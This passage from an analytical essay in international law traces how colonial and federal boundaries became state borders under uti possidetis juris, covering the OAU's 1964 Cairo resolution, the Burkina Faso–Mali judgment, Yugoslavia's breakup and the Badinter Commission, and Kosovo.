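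Osman presented Somalia as an exception and did not ask the summit to redraw the whole map. Britain, Italy, France and Ethiopia had divided the Somalis' grazing land in the late nineteenth century, and the borders cut across nomads' pastures along their entire length. He argued that no other African nation was separated from its own people along every one of its borders. About one and a half million Somalis lived under British, Ethiopian or French rule. He denied that their wish to unite was tribalism, saying that Somalis met the usual definition of a nation because they had one language, one religion, common customs and a continuous history.

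Osman asked for self-determination for the Somalis living next to his republic, and promised to accept whatever they freely chose. In October 1962 an official commission had found that 87 per cent of the inhabitants of Kenya's Northern Frontier District, which Britain still governed, wanted to join Somalia. Osman also proposed a permanent commission of respected Africans to conciliate and arbitrate in border disputes.

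The Ethiopian prime minister, Aklilu Habte-Wold, answered at once. He maintained that an international treaty governed the border, although nobody had yet marked it on the ground, and that the Somali republic would not exist without that treaty. He added that history had no record of a Somali state, whereas Ethiopia had once stretched from the Red Sea to the Indian Ocean. He therefore argued that Africans should respect the colonisers' lines "whether they are good or bad", and that Somalia should too, because Ethiopia would otherwise make claims of its own. He did not take up Osman's offer to abide by a vote. His reply was a strong answer to a historical claim, but Osman had mostly argued from the wishes of the people living in the area.

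Morocco based its case on history. Its government held that France had attached to Algeria desert regions, among them Tindouf, whose people had owed allegiance to the Moroccan sultans, and it claimed Mauritania on similar grounds. On this view, colonial borders were part of the injury that independence should repair. Morocco had also been a state long before the French arrived, so it did not see itself as the heir of a colonial province. The notes to Touval (1967), *The Organization of African Unity and African Borders*, record that Ferhat Abbas, then head of Algeria's provisional government, signed a secret agreement with Morocco in July 1961 to negotiate over the border once Algeria was free, and that Morocco published it during the 1963 war. Uti possidetis juris lets neighbours agree on a different line, so the agreement would have given Morocco's case some support even under that rule,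 although it did not settle where the border should be.

Accounts differ on how Morocco and Somalia opposed the Cairo resolution. Yusuf writes that they were the only states to vote against it, while Small writes only that they "resisted" it. The official text includes no vote count and no reservation by any state, although the same document mentions a separate vote on the location of the OAU's headquarters. Morocco's written reservation cannot have been a response to the resolution, although some histories connect it with Cairo. Morocco attached it to its signature of the OAU charter in September 1963, and Touval's notes cite a printing of it from the spring of 1964, months before the summit. Somalia's National Assembly responded to Cairo with its own resolution in October 1964. There is good evidence that both governments rejected the pledge, but little evidence of a formal vote.

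Yusuf observes that both objectors, Somalia and Morocco, had irredentist claims, meaning claims to a neighbour's land on the ground that the claimant's people lived there or that it had once held the land. Most of the states that supported the resolution also had border disputes, but a government can accept the border at independence and still insist that it runs ten kilometres further east. Somalia and Morocco objected to the inherited borders themselves, wherever they ran.

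### War and judgment over the Agacher strip

Mali and Upper Volta, which was renamed Burkina Faso in 1984, had the more common kind of dispute. Both accepted the border they had inherited from France but disagreed about where it ran through the Agacher strip, a dry belt roughly 160 kilometres long. Their troops clashed there in 1974. In 1983 they agreed to send the case to a chamber of the International Court of Justice, a small panel of its judges. While the case was pending, they fought again for five days from Christmas Day 1985. The judges ordered both sides to avoid further fighting and ruled on the border in December 1986.

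The two governments had asked for a decision based on "the intangibility of frontiers inherited from colonization", which the judges treated as a request to apply uti possidetis juris. Both countries had belonged to French West Africa, so their border had been an administrative line within one empire, and French colonial law was the natural place to look for it. France had complicated the search by abolishing Upper Volta in 1932, dividing it among its neighbours, and restoring it in 1947 within its 1932 boundaries. The judges therefore had to reconstruct the 1932 line and check whether officials had changed it between 1947 and independence in 1960.

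The judges examined administrative orders, letters and maps. Where other evidence was lacking, they relied on a map that the French national mapping institute had made just before independence. Nothing showed how the line ran through a pool at Soum, so they divided the water equally as a matter of fairness. The final border split the disputed area into roughly equal parts, and both governments accepted it. As in the Spanish American cases, the judges could determine most of the border, but not all of it, from the old administration's documents.

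The judges also described uti possidetis juris as a general principle, "logically connected with the phenomenon of the obtaining of independence, wherever it occurs". In their view, African leaders had "deliberately defined and stressed" the principle at Cairo, but the leaders' declarations only confirmed a rule that already existed. If so, the rule would bind Somalia and Morocco even though they opposed the resolution, and a new state on another continent would also inherit its administrative lines as borders.

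The judges acknowledged that they did not need to show that the principle was firmly established, because both governments had asked them to apply it. Their statement that it applies to independence everywhere is therefore a dictum, a remark that the decision does not depend on. Yusuf complains that they supported it with little beyond the rule's Spanish American origins and its supposed adoption in Africa.

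Tamburini (2026), in *Freezing colonial borders*, argues that the Agacher case turned uti possidetis juris into a foundational doctrine of postcolonial statehood. That would place the decisive step at The Hague in 1986, more than twenty years after the OAU's leaders met in Cairo. Lawyers in Spanish America similarly read the Latin phrase back into older texts. But Small quotes the international lawyer Malcolm Shaw, who thought that the 1964 resolution itself marked Africa's acceptance of a new territorial regime based on the legal validity of colonial frontiers.

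### Yusuf's case against the equation

Yusuf challenged this reading in a 2013 opinion, in a dispute between Burkina Faso and Niger. He agreed with the court's decision on the border but thought that his colleagues had again confused the OAU's pledge with uti possidetis juris. He wrote that the two principles were "neither identical nor equivalent".

Yusuf first pointed out that no official document of the OAU or its successor on conflicts and borders refers to uti possidetis juris. By itself this is weak evidence, since several Spanish American treaties applied the rule without its Latin name. His better point is that the African texts also provide no method for choosing between a colonial decree and the district officer's actual practice, which is the choice that the word "juris" settles.

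The drafting history supports him. He quotes Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the Egyptian scholar who later headed the United Nations, who observed that nobody explicitly invoked the American precedent in the preparatory work for Addis Ababa or in the leaders' opening speeches. Boutros-Ghali regretted the absence of an African version of uti possidetis. He suggested that the drafters may have doubted that everyone would approve it, or feared that it would look like a ratification of the 1885 Berlin treaty, in which European powers had agreed rules for their claims in Africa. Nkrumah mentioned Latin America in his speech, but as a warning of what happens to a continent that stays divided.

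Yusuf's third argument is about where the borders came from. Citing the geographer Michel Foucher, he estimates that only about a quarter of African boundaries had been administrative lines within one empire. Most of the others came from treaties between empires, such as Britain and France. Ethiopia and Liberia had mostly fixed theirs by treaty with neighbouring colonial powers. Some territories were under United Nations trusteeship, and the governing power could not change the terms without UN approval.

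Uti possidetis juris is not needed for a border set by treaty. The border was already international before independence, and a judge can locate it by reading the treaty. The judges held in 1986 that a new state must respect existing international frontiers under a general rule of succession, whether or not anyone calls that rule uti possidetis. But if the name is optional for three quarters of the continent's borders, those borders are poor evidence that Africa adopted the Spanish American doctrine.

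Independence also did not always leave the colonial units intact. British and Italian Somaliland united. The northern part of the British Cameroons joined Nigeria, and the southern part joined the former French Cameroon. British Togoland became part of Ghana after a plebiscite, while a single trust territory split into Rwanda and Burundi. Yusuf concludes that the OAU protected its members' territory as it stood after independence and did not intend to give colonial law new authority over them.

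Finally, he reads the pledge as provisional, putting borders in a "holding pattern" until the governments concerned settle their dispute peacefully or African states unite closely enough for the border to matter less. He bases this on the introductory clause about the Committee of Eleven, which balances preserving borders with continued work on unity. He compares the pledge to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which European governments called one another's frontiers inviolable without adopting any method for determining where they lay.

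The "holding pattern" is the weakest part of his argument. The commitment to respect borders has no time limit, and an introductory reference to a committee is weak grounds for inferring one. The union that might have ended the holding pattern has never been formed.

Yusuf also seems to understate what the Cairo resolution added to the charter. A plain ban on attacking a neighbour does not need a date, because it protects whatever frontier exists today. The heads of state chose the borders that existed on the day of independence, and such a date is an essential part of uti possidetis juris. Between two provinces of French West Africa, the only border on that day was the administrative one, so a pledge to respect it did turn a provincial limit into an international frontier. The judges of 1986 therefore had good grounds for linking the two rules on the quarter of borders that ran within one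 empire. Yusuf's objection is much stronger against their claim that all of Africa had adopted uti possidetis juris, and stronger still against extending it to the whole world.

### A border both sides say they respect

The Cairo pledge did not determine who owned the Agacher strip, over which Mali and Burkina Faso went to war. Both states were bound by the pledge, and Mali's first president had been among the leaders who argued hardest for it. Yet each government could send soldiers into the strip and maintain that it was defending the border it had at independence. To decide whose land it was, the judges needed uti possidetis juris and French administrative papers.

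A government may also want to settle a border dispute by some method other than searching for colonial title. If the pledge already contains uti possidetis juris, any two African neighbours who go to court should expect the judges to prefer a colonial decree to decades of actual administration. In Yusuf's view, they should expect this only if they have agreed to it. Burkina Faso and Niger had signed an agreement on their border in 1987, so he thought the judges needed only to interpret it, even though the line had once divided two French colonies.

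Where the rule applies depends on the same question. Yusuf regards the pledge as part of the public law of Africa, which binds only members of the African organisation. On the 1986 view, the OAU's members were describing a rule for every new state. When Yugoslavia broke up five years later, its republics had made no pledge like Cairo's, so anyone who wanted to turn their boundaries into frontiers had to rely on the broader version.

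### Article 4(b) and its critics

The African Union replaced the OAU in 2002. The pledge, originally a resolution, became part of the Union's founding treaty, the Constitutive Act of July 2000. Article 4(b) lists "respect of borders existing on achievement of independence" among the Union's principles, while the defence of members' territorial integrity appears separately as one of its objectives. Yusuf thinks this may help to distinguish the principles, though he puts little weight on it. A chamber of the International Court of Justice drew the opposite conclusion in 2005, citing Article 4(b) in a case between Benin and Niger as a fresh recognition of uti possidetis juris.

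Somalia and Morocco once rejected the principle of respecting inherited borders, but both are now parties to the Constitutive Act, which contains it in Article 4(b). Somalia belongs to the African Union, and Morocco, which left the OAU in 1984 in a quarrel over Western Sahara, joined the Union and accepted the Act in 2017.

The African Union has since paired the principle with practical help. The African Union Commission reports that the Union's Peace and Security Council, which deals with conflicts, has traced the 1964 pledge through the Constitutive Act and the Council's founding protocol of 2002. The Council also cited the Niamey Convention of 2012 on cross-border co-operation, which aims in part to settle border disputes peacefully, and praised a border programme that assists member states. This fits Yusuf's account fairly well, because African governments have added procedures for settling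 disputed borders without agreeing on one legal test for all of them.

Recent critics have focused more on the pledge's effects than on its meaning. Chemng'orem and Niyitunga (2025), in *Effects of the Uti-Possidetis Principle on State Sovereignty in Post-African Colonial Situations*, accept that keeping colonial borders helped to stabilise Africa at first. They argue that it also entrenched lines that ignore ethnic and historical realities, constrained African states' sovereignty, and caused conflicts over borders and secession. They recommend new regional legal instruments that would allow for claims to inclusion as well as continuity.

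Their evidence for the causal claim is limited. They promise survey data in the abstract, but in the methods section they describe only a review of published documents. Such a review cannot show whether different borders would have led to fewer wars. They also use "uti possidetis" for the whole decision to keep colonial borders, so their criticism applies equally to the OAU's pledge and to the courts' method of locating a border. Tamburini's narrower claim is easier to support. He argues that legal certainty about a border has coexisted with persistent tension in frontier regions, where people move constantly, security is poor and the state is weak. The 1986 judgment settled where the territory of Mali and Burkina Faso ended, but it gave neither state the means to govern up to that line.

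## How Yugoslavia's republic boundaries became state frontiers

Yugoslavia was a federation of six republics: Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina (Bosnia), Serbia, Montenegro and Macedonia. It broke up in 1991 and 1992, and the boundaries between the republics became international borders. In Spanish America and Africa, most leaders of the new states had themselves accepted the inherited lines, at least formally. Yugoslavia's leaders reached no such agreement. Slobodan Milošević, the president of Serbia, wanted different borders, and Franjo Tuđman, the president of Croatia, was also dissatisfied with the existing ones. Foreign governments decided to keep the old lines, and five foreign judges then justified that decision by uti possidetis juris.

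### The boundaries before 1991

Communist Partisans under Josip Broz Tito took power at the end of the Second World War and made Yugoslavia a federation. Many republic boundaries followed older lines. Bosnia's outline came largely from its centuries under Ottoman and then Habsburg rule, and much of the line between Slovenia and Croatia had once divided Habsburg provinces. The Partisans drew other lines themselves, notably the one between Croatia and the Serbian province of Vojvodina.

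The party commission that proposed the Vojvodina line in 1945 considered where Croats and Serbs formed majorities, so Bartoš overstates the case in writing that the party's Politburo drew the internal borders with little regard for ethnic factors. But no set of borders could have put each people in its own republic. In 1991 Serbs made up about 12 per cent of Croatia's population and nearly a third of Bosnia's, and many of them lived far from Serbia.

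While the federation lasted, this mattered little in daily life. A Serb from Knin, in Croatia, could take a job in Belgrade without a passport, and the same federal government and army protected people in both places.

The 1974 constitution made the republics' boundaries hard to change. Under Article 5, nobody could change a republic's territory without its consent, and two republics could move the boundary between them only by agreement. Spain's kings, by contrast, could redraw colonial boundaries without such consent. But Article 5 also described Yugoslavia as a single territory and required the consent of every republic and autonomous province for any change to its external frontiers. A republic that seceded without that consent therefore broke one part of Article 5 while relying on another to protect its boundaries.

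The constitution's opening principles also mentioned a right of nations to self-determination, including secession, but laid down no procedure for it. In Yugoslav usage, a nation was a people such as the Serbs or the Croats, wherever its members lived. Milošević therefore argued that the right to secede belonged to nations, not republics. In his view, if the Croats left Yugoslavia, the Serbs of Croatia could choose to stay with Serbia and take their land with them.

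### The Dutch proposal

Slovenia and Croatia declared independence on 25 June 1991. The federal army fought briefly in Slovenia, and a larger war began in Croatia between the republic's forces and local Serbs whom the army supported. The European Community, the twelve-member forerunner of the European Union, tried to mediate.

On 13 July Peter van Walsum, a senior Dutch diplomat, sent a telegram to his counterparts in the other member states on behalf of the Dutch presidency of the Community. Boonen (2015), in *Borders in Dispute*, uses documents and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Van Walsum reasoned that Yugoslavia could not survive under its existing constitution. He found it just as hard to imagine the six republics parting peacefully within their present borders, because Serbia and the federal army would not tolerate an independent Croatia that was 11 per cent Serb. Nor would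 a loose association of sovereign republics solve the problem, since a weaker central government would be less able to protect those Serbs. This led him to "a voluntary redrawing of internal borders".

Van Walsum wanted to settle the borders before independence, so that everyone would know their position. He had read that Milošević and Tuđman were discussing how to divide Bosnia, and feared that someone would otherwise move the borders by force. The senior Danish diplomat found the idea acceptable, and officials in the British Foreign Office had supported something similar in earlier briefing papers.

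The Italian and German foreign ministers, Gianni de Michelis and Hans-Dietrich Genscher, had already opposed changing the borders. De Michelis strongly supported European integration and had written in 1990 that the nation-state was obsolete. As pictures of refugees and attacks on civilians arrived from Croatia in July, other governments also came to associate new borders with ethnic expulsion. The French and Spanish representatives, whose countries faced separatists in Corsica, the Basque regions and Catalonia, joined the opponents. They said drawing borders around ethnic groups was out of date and warned that it would open a Pandora's box in the Soviet Union, Africa and perhaps western Europe. When the foreign ministers met on 29 July, none of them, including the Dutch minister, raised the Dutch idea.

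Boonen concludes that the ministers acted on a shared and mostly unexamined belief that new nation-states endanger international order. The French and Spanish governments also had an obvious interest in the outcome, which explains their part in it more simply. Either way, several governments were willing to consider other borders until the middle of July, which is evidence that they were not simply applying a settled rule.

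It is hard to say whether negotiating new borders could have worked. The two presidents most interested in doing so wanted to divide Bosnia between them, and a voluntary change would have needed the consent of Bosnia's government. Serbs, Croats and Muslims were so intermixed there that any new line would have created new minorities. But ruling out the subject also had a drawback. *Drawing a Better Line* (Ratner 1996) quotes David Owen, who later negotiated for the Community in Bosnia and thought that refusing to make the internal borders negotiable had put all later peacemaking in a "straitjacket".

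By the end of August the refusal was official policy. The member states declared that they would never recognise frontier changes that were not peaceful and agreed, and they made clear that this included the lines between republics. Craven (1996), in *The European Community Arbitration Commission on Yugoslavia*, calls the declaration highly unusual, because the lines still lay inside a single state. A peace conference opened at The Hague on 7 September under Lord Carrington, a former British foreign secretary. According to his private secretary, the only arrangement then under consideration was based on the existing borders.

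### Five constitutional judges

The Community had created a five-member Arbitration Commission in the same declaration of 27 August that called the conference. The Community appointed the presidents of three constitutional courts: Robert Badinter of France, Roman Herzog of Germany and Aldo Corasaniti of Italy. Yugoslavia's federal presidency was supposed to choose the other two members but could not agree on any names, so the first three picked the presidents of the Spanish and Belgian courts, Francisco Tomás y Valiente and Irène Petry. The members elected Badinter chairman, and the body became known as the Badinter Commission.

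The Commission answered questions from Carrington and the Community's ministers with non-binding opinions, although the Community had at first expected it to give binding decisions on disputes brought by the Yugoslav authorities. The republics had neither chosen the Commission's members nor promised to obey its rulings, as parties to an ordinary arbitration do. Craven therefore regards the opinions as advice to the conference, but considers them authoritative because the members were independent of the republics and tried to apply general international law. The members read written submissions from all six republics, the federal presidency and an assembly of Bosnian Serbs. They refused requests for oral hearings and never sent anyone to Yugoslavia to collect information.

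Carrington sent three questions on 20 November 1991:

- Serbia considered that the departing republics were seceding from a Yugoslavia that continued to exist. The others considered that Yugoslavia was breaking up and that all six republics were its equal successors. Carrington asked for the Commission's opinion on the matter.
- Serbia wanted to know whether the Serbs of Croatia and Bosnia, "as one of the constituent peoples of Yugoslavia", had the right to self-determination.
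- Serbia also asked whether its internal boundaries with Croatia and Bosnia could "be regarded as frontiers in terms of public international law".

### Opinion No. 1: a state in dissolution

The Commission answered Carrington's own question on 29 November. It treated a state's existence as a question of fact, on which a constitution is only one piece of evidence. The members reasoned that a federal state exists only while its central bodies represent its parts and hold effective power. By then, voters in Slovenia, Croatia and Macedonia had supported independence in referendums, and Bosnia's parliament had declared the republic sovereign over the objections of its Serb community. The federal presidency, courts and army no longer represented the whole country. Thousands of people had died, and neither the federal authorities nor those of the republics could make a ceasefire hold. The Commission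 concluded that Yugoslavia was "in the process of dissolution".

The choice between "secession" and "dissolution" had large consequences. If Slovenia and Croatia were seceding, a smaller Yugoslavia would keep its seat at the United Nations and could claim territorial integrity, whereas dissolution would leave no Yugoslavia to object.

Bartoš thinks secession describes the process better than dissolution. A state does not cease to exist because it loses land and people, and Yugoslavia had grown around Serbia, which could have continued it. He also points out that calling the process dissolution helped the Community politically. If Yugoslavia no longer existed, outside governments could hardly be accused of interfering in its affairs, and they could make Serbia and Montenegro wait for recognition as a new state.

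His objection has some force, but the facts in November 1991 supported the Commission. Four of the six republics were leaving the federation, and the federal institutions had stopped working for the country as a whole. But a finding of dissolution does not identify the successors. A state can break up into its republics, its peoples, or whatever areas rival armies hold.

### Opinion No. 2: rights without territory

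In January 1992 the Commission considered how the right to self-determination applied to the Serbs of Croatia and Bosnia. Serb leaders in both republics had already proclaimed autonomous Serb territories and were seeking recognition for them, just as the republics' governments were seeking it for their own states. The Commission acknowledged that international law did not spell out all the implications of this right. But it held that, whatever the circumstances, the right "must not involve changes to existing frontiers at the time of independence" unless the states concerned agreed.

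This assumed the point in dispute. The dispute was about lines inside Yugoslavia, not external borders such as the one with Greece. The internal lines were "existing frontiers" only if the answer to Serbia's other question was yes.

The Commission offered the Serbs other rights in place of territory. Croatia and Bosnia had to give them every protection that international law grants to minorities. The Commission also suggested that the republics could agree to let Serbs choose their nationality. In *The Opinions of the Badinter Arbitration Committee*, Pellet explains that a Serb in Bosnia could then be a Serbian national and still vote in Bosnian local elections, without any change to the borders.

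Pellet's scheme separates a person's nation from the land they live on. It might have worked between friendly governments, but by January 1992 Croatia had been at war for half a year. The legal guarantees were also weak. Craven notes that no human rights treaty was yet devoted to minorities, and that only one article in a general United Nations covenant covered them. The Commission described minority rights as peremptory, meaning that no state may contract out of them, but Craven finds little support for that. The Serbs of Croatia therefore had to rely on promises from a government that many of them were already fighting.

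### Opinion No. 3: from boundary to frontier

The Commission issued its opinion on the boundaries on 11 January 1992. It first noted that the situation was still changing, and that its answer would apply once one or more independent states had formed. It then laid down four principles.

1. All states must respect Yugoslavia's external frontiers. The Commission cited the Charter of the United Nations, the 1970 declaration on friendly relations between states, and the Helsinki Final Act.
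2. The lines between Croatia and Serbia, between Bosnia and Serbia, and possibly between other neighbouring new states, could change only by free agreement.
3. "Except where otherwise agreed", the former boundaries became frontiers under the protection of international law. This followed from respect for the territorial status quo and, in particular, from uti possidetis.
4. A change that anyone made by force would have no legal effect.

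Most of this was ordinary law about borders between states. The third principle extended that law to Yugoslavia's internal boundaries by making them state borders. The Commission supported this principle with the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on Burkina Faso and Mali. It acknowledged that states had first used uti possidetis for decolonisation in America and Africa, but quoted the judges' remark that the principle is connected with independence "wherever it occurs". It added that the principle applied "all the more readily" because Article 5 of the Yugoslav constitution protected the republics' boundaries.

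Craven observes that, in the three opinions taken together, the Commission used uti possidetis to identify the republics as the presumptive states, and so to deny that status to the Serb territories inside Croatia and Bosnia. Uti possidetis normally determines only where a new state's borders lie, once something else has established that the state exists. Craven justifies reading the opinions together by saying, mistakenly, that the Commission delivered them on one day. Six weeks separated Opinion No. 1 from Opinion No. 3, but reading them together is still justified because Opinion No. 3 expressly starts from the finding of dissolution.

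### How far the 1986 judgment reached

The sharpest legal criticism concerns the Commission's quotation from the judgment, which ends with an ellipsis after the words "fratricidal struggles". Bartoš points out that the original sentence goes on to mention challenges to frontiers "following the withdrawal of the administering power", which is the language of decolonisation. Elsewhere in the judgment, the court described the rule as firmly established in cases of decolonisation. Bartoš thinks it inconceivable that the case supports any wider application of the rule. Radan, in *The Break-up of Yugoslavia and International Law*, likewise finds no principled legal basis for turning the internal borders into international ones.

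The omission matters. The missing words do not rule out a broader reading of "wherever it occurs", but they make it likelier that the judges meant wherever a colony becomes independent, in Africa as much as in Spanish America. Craven reads the passage this way and cites one of the 1986 judges, François Luchaire, who warned in a separate opinion against confusing decolonisation with independence in general. The passage the Commission quoted was also only a dictum, so the Commission based its extension of the principle to Europe on a truncated sentence that had not decided the earlier case.

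Bartoš also objects to the use of Article 5, arguing that if Yugoslavia was dissolving, its constitution could not bind anyone. The Commission has a better defence here, because Article 5, like the old Spanish decrees, can serve as evidence without being binding. It shows that the republics' boundaries had firm legal standing before the break-up. The Commission was still selective, because it cited the paragraphs that protected the republics but not the one that protected Yugoslavia's external frontiers.

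Older European practice does not support the Commission. After the First World War, the victors broke up empires with little regard for internal lines. Hungary kept only a third of its territory, though its frontiers had been stable for centuries, and Poland failed to recover its borders of 1772. Bartoš also cites the Åland Islands, whose Swedish-speaking people wanted to leave Finland after the fall of the Russian empire. The League of Nations' jurists thought that self-determination could apply while sovereignty was unsettled, and he infers that a dissolving state's boundaries need not hold. Simmler (1999), in *Selbstbestimmungsrecht der Völker contra uti possidetis?*, reads the case differently. The jurists accepted that Finland could leave Russia, but found no right for the islanders to leave Finland. On that reading, the case supports Croatia better than it supports the Serbs of Croatia.

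The law had also changed since 1919, and states could no longer acquire territory by force. Two other federations broke up at about the same time as Yugoslavia. The Soviet Union divided along the boundaries of its fifteen republics, and Czechoslovakia along the line between its two. Bartoš does not count these as support, because the Czech–Slovak line was centuries older than the federation and the Baltic states rejected Soviet changes to their pre-war borders. He is right that a matching result does not prove that anyone felt bound by a rule, but some twenty new states appeared within about two years, nearly all within the lines of their old republics. By the end of 1992, far more state practice supported the Commission's extension than when the members wrote it.

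### Lines for people who expected to share a state

Ratner bases his objection more on the purpose of internal boundaries than on precedent. The people who drew these boundaries and the people who lived with them expected everyone to go on sharing one state. In 1954 the Soviet leadership transferred Crimea from the Russian republic to the Ukrainian one. Such a transfer harms the inhabitants little while both republics belong to the same country, but a great deal when the boundary becomes a frontier. Bartoš adds that an internal boundary serves to hold a state together by dividing power within it, whereas an international border separates one state's laws, taxes and citizens from another's. He thinks colonies were closer to separate states than Yugoslavia's republics were, because colonial governors often acted independently.

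Ratner and Bartoš are right about what happened to people like the Serbs of Knin, who had belonged to one of Yugoslavia's largest peoples and became a minority in a foreign state without moving. But their objection that the boundaries were not meant to become frontiers also applies to the lines colonial officials drew. In one respect the republics had a stronger claim than most Spanish provinces, since each had its own parliament and government, and nobody could move its boundary without its consent.

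Bartoš argues that the rule may also discourage compromise, because a government that expects any self-governing region to become a state within its existing borders has a reason to refuse autonomy to its minorities. Bartoš gives no case, however, in which a government refused autonomy because of the Commission's opinion.

Pellet defends the Commission most directly. He regards respect for the frontiers that exist at independence as a universal norm, and thinks Europeans would be foolish to abandon a principle that former colonies had been wise to adopt. He stresses that the principle allows negotiation, and cites an interview in which Croatia's foreign minister did not rule out "slight modifications" of the borders. Pellet stated in a French article that he had advised the Commission as an expert consultant, so he was not a neutral observer.

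Pellet's argument also confuses two rules. He describes the territorial integrity of states as the principle that Latin America invented and Africa then applied, but the Latin American rule was uti possidetis juris. Judge Yusuf later criticised the International Court of Justice for the same confusion. Pellet also calls the norm peremptory, a term lawyers reserve for rules that states cannot set aside by agreement. The term may fit the ban on taking territory by force, but it does not fit uti possidetis, because neighbouring states can agree on a different border.

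The British international lawyer Malcolm Shaw also defended the extension. In a passage that Boonen quotes, he applies the rule to new states in general, without limiting it to former colonies. On this view, there is no reason to treat a Yugoslav republic differently from a French colony, since each needs a border on the day it becomes a state.

The defenders' best argument is that there was no workable alternative. Bartoš proposes recognising the new states and settling their borders later, as happened with Poland after 1918 and Israel in 1948, but both countries fought wars over their territory in their first years. Craven doubts much of the Commission's reasoning, yet still thinks the republic lines were a better short-term choice than lines based on nationalist feeling or military control. He is less sure that they offered a lasting settlement. The Commission's position was therefore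 stronger as policy than as a reading of existing law.

### War and the settlements of 1995

The Community recognised Slovenia and Croatia on 15 January 1992, four days after Opinion No. 3. By then Serb forces held more than a quarter of Croatia and had proclaimed a republic there, the Krajina. Bosnia's voters chose independence in a referendum that most Bosnian Serbs boycotted, and the Community recognised Bosnia in April, as full-scale war began. About 100,000 people died in Bosnia over the next three and a half years. Bosnian Serb forces held roughly 70 per cent of the country at their peak.

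Under uti possidetis de facto, which gives territory to whoever holds it, the map of 1993 would have included two more Serb states or a much larger Serbia. Neither came about. In 1995 the Croatian army retook most of the Krajina, and some 150,000 to 200,000 Serbs fled. Under an agreement that November, the last Serb-held district, eastern Slavonia, returned to Croatia after a period of United Nations administration. In Bosnia, Croat and Bosnian government offensives and NATO air strikes pushed the Serb forces back to about half the country. The Dayton agreement, negotiated in the United States the same month, kept Bosnia a single state within its old republic boundary.

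Inside that boundary, which followed the constitution of 1974, the agreement divided Bosnia into two largely self-governing parts, a Serb republic with 49 per cent of the land and a federation of Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims) and Croats with 51 per cent. Bartoš calls this a de facto re-partition. Boonen attributes it to different people from those who had insisted on the borders in 1991. Military officers gained influence in the talks after the war had discredited the politicians' plan, and they favoured lines that armies could defend. The resulting internal line mostly reflected where the fighting had stopped.

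Serbia's government accepted the republic lines only at Dayton, where Milošević agreed on behalf of the new Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro) that it and Bosnia would recognise each other within their international borders. He had refused the same principle in 1991, before more than three years of international sanctions and the defeat of the Croatian Serbs.

### What the Commission's opinions changed

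Some critics blame uti possidetis for the war, arguing that it blocked a peaceful settlement based on self-determination. Simmler rejects the charge as unjustified, and the dates support her as far as the Commission is concerned, because the war in Croatia was already half a year old when the Commission issued Opinion No. 3. Owen's complaint is harder to dismiss because it concerns the Community's policy of the previous summer, which was in place well before the fighting in Bosnia began.

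Given the same dates, the Commission deserves only limited credit for preserving the borders. The foreign ministers had settled on the republic boundaries by August 1991, and Craven describes Opinion No. 3 as a legal rationalisation of what they had already declared. The ministers also did not follow the Commission's advice when it was inconvenient. The Commission found that Macedonia met the Community's conditions for recognition and that Croatia still fell short on minority rights, but the Community recognised Croatia and, in deference to Greece, delayed recognising Macedonia.

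The opinions had more effect on other questions. The finding that Yugoslavia had dissolved helped persuade the United Nations that Serbia and Montenegro could not simply inherit its seat. In 1993 their government complained that other states were treating the Commission's advice as judgments. The Commission also set a precedent outside decolonisation, which lawyers have argued over in later cases such as Kosovo and Quebec.

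Armies decided who lived where and who governed each district, but foreign recognition seems to have determined which of these results could become permanent borders. The Bosnian Serbs had an army, a parliament and most of the country for three years, but still ended up as part of Bosnia because the outside powers would accept no settlement that moved the republic line. The effects of force and recognition are harder to separate in Croatia. Foreign governments never recognised the Krajina, but it lasted until the Croatian army was strong enough to destroy it.

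### Slovenia and Croatia in court

Neither Slovenia nor Croatia had a large minority living on the other side of their common boundary, and they did not fight over it. They agreed that the republic line of 25 June 1991 was their border but disagreed about where it ran in several places, much as Mali and Burkina Faso had. In 2009 they sent the dispute to a five-member tribunal.

The tribunal gave its award in June 2017. It started the land border from the limits of the two republics' land registers, which matched along most of the line. The Bay of Piran was harder, because Yugoslavia had never divided its coastal waters between the republics. The tribunal therefore turned to acts of administration, as in Spanish America. It looked at which republic's authorities had policed the bay and regulated fishing there before independence, and gave Slovenia about three quarters of it.

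Croatia had withdrawn from the case in 2015, after newspapers published secret conversations between a Slovenian official and the arbitrator Slovenia had appointed. The tribunal replaced the arbitrator and carried on, but Croatia refused to implement the award.

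## Choosing the unit and the date

Uti possidetis juris applies only after someone has decided which units become states and on which day their boundaries count. Slovenia and Croatia both accepted that the republics were the units and that 25 June 1991 was the day, so the tribunal only had to find the line. In many disputes, the parties don't agree on these points. Empires and federations contain boundaries of several ranks, and their governments move them from time to time. Two governments can both demand respect for the inherited line while one means the edge of a province and the other means the edge of the republic around it, and the principle can't settle which boundary to use.

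### Kosovo, one rank too low

Kosovo, an autonomous province of Serbia with a mostly Albanian population, declared independence in October 1991. The European Community refused to consider its application because recognition was open only to republics, whose boundaries the Badinter Commission soon afterwards called frontiers. Only Albania recognised Kosovo's claim, according to Jankov and Ćorić in *The legality of Uti Possidetis in the definition of Kovoso’s legal status*.

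Kosovo's leaders replied that the difference in rank was mostly nominal. Under the 1974 constitution, the province had its own constitution, legislature and finances, and its representatives sat in the federal bodies beside those of the republics. Article 5, which the Commission cited in support of the republics' boundaries, also required a province's consent to any change in its territory. But the constitution's drafters deliberately withheld the rank of republic because Yugoslav doctrine reserved it for nations, and the Albanians counted only as a "nationality" because they had a state of their own next door. That is a poor reason to think Kosovo's boundary less definite than Croatia's.

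The date mattered too, because Serbia took away most of the province's autonomy in 1989 and 1990. Kosovo looked far more like a republic in 1988 than when it applied for recognition. When Martti Ahtisaari, a United Nations envoy, proposed supervised independence in 2007, he defined Kosovo by its boundaries on 31 December 1988.

War and foreign support took Kosovo out of Serbia's control. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia until Serbian forces left the province. UN Security Council Resolution 1244 then put Kosovo under UN administration but left it formally inside Yugoslavia. Jankov and Ćorić trace this arrangement to the Commission's reading of uti possidetis. This seems doubtful, because the resolution relies on territorial integrity, a separate rule.

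Kosovo declared independence again in 2008, and about a hundred governments have recognised it. The International Court of Justice advised in 2010 that the declaration had not broken international law, but did not say whether Kosovo was a state. The United States government insisted that Kosovo "cannot be seen as a precedent for any other situation in the world today" (quoted in Griffiths 2020, *Secessionist Strategy and Tactical Variation in the Pursuit of Independence*).

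Serbia still regards the outer border of its old republic as the inherited line. Kosovo's government uses the provincial boundary instead, and applies it to the northern municipalities too, where many Serbs want to remain in Serbia. One of those municipalities, Leposavić, belonged to central Serbia until 1959, so an earlier date would produce a third line.

### Abkhazia and South Ossetia

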